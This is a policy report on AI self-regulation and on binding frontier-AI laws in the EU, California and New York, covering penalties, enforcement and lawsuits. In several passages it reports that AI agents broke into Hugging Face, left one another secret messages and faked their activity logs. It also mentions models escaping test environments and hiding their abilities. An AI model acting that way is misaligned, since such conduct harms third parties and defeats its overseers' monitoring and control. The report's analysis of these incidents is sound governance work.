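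Some treaties may do harm. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) reports that the review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to the most harmful effects, including more child labour. Mathieu Poirier, a professor there, suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and then face few consequences for ignoring them. King and Lenox worried about a similar problem in the chemical industry, where membership could act as a "smoke screen" that made poor performers look like everyone else.

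These results need some caution because governments do not choose at random which treaties to enforce. They may accept penalties mainly where they already want to comply, in which case the treaty would have worked fairly well without penalties. Trade treaties also have a natural form of enforcement, since a country that loses exports can raise its own tariffs in return.

Another of the review's findings favours soft law. Effective treaties seemed to work through socialisation, meaning that governments came to see certain conduct as normal. Studies of longer-term legal effects found much smaller effects from ratification and none from a treaty's entry into force. If that is right, a declaration without legal force could achieve part of what a treaty does, provided that the countries or companies that matter most take part.

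### Conditions for success in frontier AI

Five conditions recur in the more successful programmes: few firms, a shared reputation, measurable results, outside checks and a credible threat. King's list of conditions for effective self-regulation overlaps with these and includes pressure from government or campaigners, impartial evaluation, and a forum where members can revise the rules. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

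The AI industry clearly has few firms. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026 and twenty signed the Seoul commitments, compared with 130 to 160 chemical companies in Responsible Care. Firms in a small group can notice who is shirking, and the largest may gain enough from a safe industry to act even if others do not. But the European car industry also had few large firms, and it missed its target. The nuclear operators were few and competed little with one another, whereas AI developers compete intensely.

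The firms also partly share a reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after a major crisis in the American chemical industry, an accident at one company harmed the others more than it would have before. The harm shrank once the industry formed a self-regulatory body. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 likewise led to calls for rules for every developer. But Anthropic's share price rose when it announced a pause, which suggests that investors can tell the companies apart.

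A shared reputation gives companies a reason to make the industry safer, but also a reason to make it look safer. King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect its members by working on public perception instead of the underlying problem. A visible AI safety body that reassured politicians would benefit its members in the same way, even if it didn't change how companies test their models.

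AI is weakest on measurable results. Economists could expose Responsible Care's poor record only because a separate law made factories report their toxic releases. Anyone can measure the sugar in a drink, and governments test the emissions of cars. The best public scores for AI companies mostly count policies and disclosures, which are closer to Responsible Care's list of management practices than to measurements of toxic releases.

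Developers could already measure some results, such as how often a model gets out of its test environment, how long staff take to notice, and how many known tricks still get past its safeguards. The figures would be comparable only if every company measured them in the same way. Catastrophes can't be measured like this. King and Lenox left even ordinary chemical accidents out of their measure because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single firm.

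The accord is bringing in outside auditors, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that their checks will achieve little if they only confirm that a company has the right procedures. In Denmark, companies that received a tax rebate had to complete verified energy audits and carry out every measure the audits identified that would pay for itself quickly enough, or repay the rebate. An equivalent for AI would tie the auditor's findings to something the company wants, such as a government contract.

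None of the agencies behind the accord can shut down a model as the nuclear regulator could shut down a plant. The remaining pressure is the threat of a law, which had already faded in Washington when the companies signed. Carmakers faced a vague threat of legislation for years and still fell behind, while many makers of milk drinks acted when faced with a specific tax that already applied to similar drinks. A bill that specifies a duty, a deadline and a penalty should therefore influence AI companies more than a general warning that Congress might regulate.

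What a programme asks of its members probably matters as much as any of these conditions. Morgenstern and Pizer think voluntary programmes can achieve more in a new field that nobody has examined closely, because cheap improvements remain. OpenAI's unused monitoring tool suggests that AI safety is such a field. But the two economists found no solid evidence that voluntary action can produce "sharp and truly fundamental improvements". Holding back a finished model while rivals release theirs is also a much larger sacrifice than any the cement makers or biscuit companies faced.

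## What binding AI laws have changed so far

Binding rules for frontier AI are much newer than the sugar levy or the limits on car emissions. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, and New York's RAISE Act will not apply until January 1, 2027. By early December, no fine under these laws had become public, and no regulator had announced an order to delay or withdraw a model. The record so far consists mostly of published documents, formal questions, one disputed breach and a major incident that the reporting rules did not cover.

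### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carries this risk. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the developers' main duties are to keep technical documentation, summarise their training data, test the model for weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

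The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns these duties into more detailed steps. Signing it is voluntary, and most of the relevant developers have signed. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show another way that it meets them.

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. During that year its AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and it still prefers to start with these. If they fail, it can now demand information, test a model itself, order safety measures, fine the developer, or request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This resembles Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom and loss of market access at the top.

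The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* dates to July 27, 2026, moved several other deadlines. The main rules for high-risk AI systems, which had been due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The amendments did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Legal deadlines can evidently slip by more than a year, as companies' own deadlines can, but European lawmakers had to pass an amendment in public to move them.

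The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office can therefore examine a chatbot together with the model it runs on.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU figure. Most of its duties cover only "large" developers, those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the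 risks from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The release-day deadline would have mattered for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could use about three weeks before Google published its model card. SB 53 has no exception for releases that a company calls experimental, but it does exempt giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. Google might have tried to rely on that exemption, but its argument would have been weak for a product open to everyone.

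New York's law was originally stricter than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 brought it close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, so the state will be able to update some requirements without a new statute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists regulatory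 oversight and incident response among the remaining differences. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
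| What they must publish | A summary of training data | A safety framework, and a risk summary with each new model | Much the same as in California |
| What they must report to the authorities | Models with systemic risk and serious incidents | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; regular summaries of internal risks | Critical safety incidents |
| Who enforces | The Commission's AI Office | The state's attorney general | The attorney general and the Department of Financial Services |
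| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

South Korea and China also have binding rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and manage risks, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. China has regulated public generative AI services since August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. China's rules can stop a product before launch, unlike California's, but they focus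 on what chatbots tell the public rather than on loss of control of powerful models.

### Who decides what is safe

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make the voluntary safety framework a legal requirement but do not prescribe what it should say. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

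If a company's framework promises not to release a model until its safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing, California can fine the company under SB 53 for releasing it at 95 percent. The same release would be legal if the framework had said 90 percent. The company can also lower the threshold from 99 to 90 percent without advance notice, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public therefore has much less protection under SB 53 when a company openly weakens its rules than when it secretly breaks them.

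To set the safety level itself, a law would have to write the 99 percent figure into the statute or let a regulator choose the figure. California came somewhat closer to this with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, regardless of a company's own policy.

The AI Act lies between the two kinds of law. Companies write their own frameworks and define their own risk tiers, but the AI Office can find the safeguards inadequate and order better ones. One rule in the Omnibus leaves companies no discretion. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Lawmakers could draft that ban because they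 could describe the harmful product, whereas there is no agreed test for when a model is too good at hacking to release.

### A million dollars and three percent

OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, by Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A company with half of that, $50 billion a year, would face these maximum penalties:

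| | Maximum | Share of yearly revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| RAISE Act, a repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | About half an hour |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |

The EU's maximum penalty is 1,500 times California's. If regulators catch a quarter of all breaches, the maximum under California's SB 53 deters only breaches that would gain a company less than $250,000, while the EU's deters those that would gain it up to $375 million.

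California could collect more by proving several violations. The penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, ties the amount to the severity of each violation but does not explain how to count violations. If a company ignores its framework for a month, a court might find one violation or thirty. Even thirty would cost the company only $30 million, though a public lawsuit by the state could damage its reputation more than the fine would.

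The EU's power to remove a model from its market may matter more than the fine. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, the largest possible fine of $1.5 billion equals about eight weeks of European sales. Losing the market for longer than that would cost the company more than the fine, and rivals would sign up its customers in the meantime.

### A breach that depends on one sentence

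The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

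OpenAI admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range independence, so it relied on substitute tests. If a case went to court, a judge would therefore have to interpret OpenAI's own document about an ability that only the company had measured in detail. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no case over the release has become public.

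A year earlier, a critic who found such a gap could only embarrass the company. Now the gap could also cost the company money, so every developer has a reason to check its framework before a launch. A cautious lawyer might recommend clearer promises, but could just as easily recommend vaguer ones.

### The incident nobody had to report

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, says the law did not require OpenAI to report the July break-in at Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of that office told legislators on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

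California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury or a death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

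In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the break-in met any of these conditions, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes the case for deception considerably stronger than it was when Snow spoke. The link to catastrophe is still hard to prove, because nobody was hurt and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

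The state might not have learned much from a compulsory report. The law's reporting form requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymised yearly summary is not due until 2027. The public learned far more from OpenAI's own disclosure and from METR and Redwood. But OpenAI set the terms of METR and Redwood's investigation. It limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

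This result is awkward for a law meant mainly to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their safety practices while giving the government the means to verify them. It argues that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

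Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened a formal investigation of the break-in. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September but did not name SB 53 as its basis, so the investigation could rest largely on older laws. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta said developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" not to carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing. By September 30 OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of misbehaviour by its models.

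### Europe's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that more than 30 developers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

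In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office had first looked at what the two companies disclosed voluntarily about their agents' break-ins and found it insufficient. The AI Office can require companies to provide more information, whereas an investigator relying on voluntary cooperation can only ask for it.

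However, lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. On a strict reading, OpenAI would owe most of its duties for that model only after launch. But the duty to notify the Commission starts during development, so the Act does cover unreleased models in part.

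In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. The Commission had not announced any finding against either company.

### Effects on companies

SB 53 and the AI Act have probably changed developers' documents more than their models. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. OpenAI tried to clarify its own framework in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, which SB 53 would have required in some form anyway. But the large developers were already publishing frameworks and model reports, as the California legislature acknowledged in the text of SB 53. For them, the laws add the risk of being punished for a breach, and outsiders can hardly observe the effect of that risk.

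Binding laws should have a larger effect on developers that had published little, but so far that effect is hard to find. In June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute found no full framework from Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. All four are based outside the United States, some may fall below the law's thresholds, and California has not said publicly whether it considers any of them covered.

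Companies delayed several models and training runs in 2026, but no regulator announced an order requiring any of these delays. SB 53 may have added some pressure on OpenAI to pause in August, but its fines of at most $1 million per violation cannot have been the main reason OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable models.

OpenAI's lobbying has changed more visibly. It opposed SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to improve cybersecurity throughout development and to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, the stage at which its own models escaped.

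### What the laws cost

OpenAI said its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The statement is good evidence that careful development is expensive, but poor evidence that complying with SB 53 is, because the law did not require those measures. SB 53 requires a framework, some reports and honesty about both, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue can easily afford.

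The stricter version that OpenAI wants would cost more. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that it could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers, since newer ones would have to hire safety staff and buy monitoring technology. A year earlier, OpenAI itself warned Newsom that early-stage companies often could not afford such costs. Kimura accepts that the protections may still be necessary. The revenue threshold also exempts most small developers, though a legislature could lower it later.

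Lawmaking can also cause delay. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 about 22 months before the break-in, after critics had called its concerns hypothetical. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the incident, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state policy by about two years. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, and nobody can know whether an audit would have caught the problem. SB 53 supports part of the case for voluntary rules, because its definition of an incident was out of date within seven months of taking effect.

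### Small regulators and distant developers

The EU needs staff to use its strong powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. For comparison, Anthropic said in November that it was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work. In California, only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so a watchdog like The Midas Project or a company that a model has attacked cannot.

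The laws also have limited reach. A developer that does not sell in Europe can avoid most of the AI Act, and one that never releases its best model may avoid much of it too. SB 53 covers internal use a little better because it requires developers to send regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. But developers write these summaries themselves, and the law exempts the summaries from public disclosure.

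American state AI laws also face a threat from the federal government. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Companies deciding how much to spend on complying with a state law have to consider that it might not survive.

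### Bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go well beyond disclosure, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The three proposals differ mainly in how much the regulator could demand. The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

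Another discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework but pre-empt state and local laws on model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft could conflict with new Californian proposals on testing and self-improving AI. If the federal rules were weaker than the state rules they replaced, developers could have fewer binding duties than they do now. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the most restrictive bill, which would ban superintelligent AI.

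None of these proposals is law. The next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Suing under older laws

Two lawsuits from 2026 test whether existing law can restrain AI developers. Florida's attorney general filed one. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed the other against OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in San Francisco on November 12, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the nonprofits also named Meta and SpaceX's AI division, rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

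A court order would avoid two weaknesses of SB 53. It could stop conduct rather than impose a penalty of up to $1 million, and a judge could apply a general standard of fairness to a danger that no legislator had foreseen. But the nonprofits want a court to halt an entire line of research because of harm that has not happened yet, which judges are usually reluctant to do, particularly while Congress is debating the same question. A narrower suit over a specific incident, such as the class action about Hugging Face, seems more likely to succeed because it has an identifiable injury.

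These suits could also make companies say less in public, because warnings, like promises, can become evidence in court. If Amodei's essays and Altman's speeches are used against their companies, company lawyers will probably advise them to make fewer such statements.
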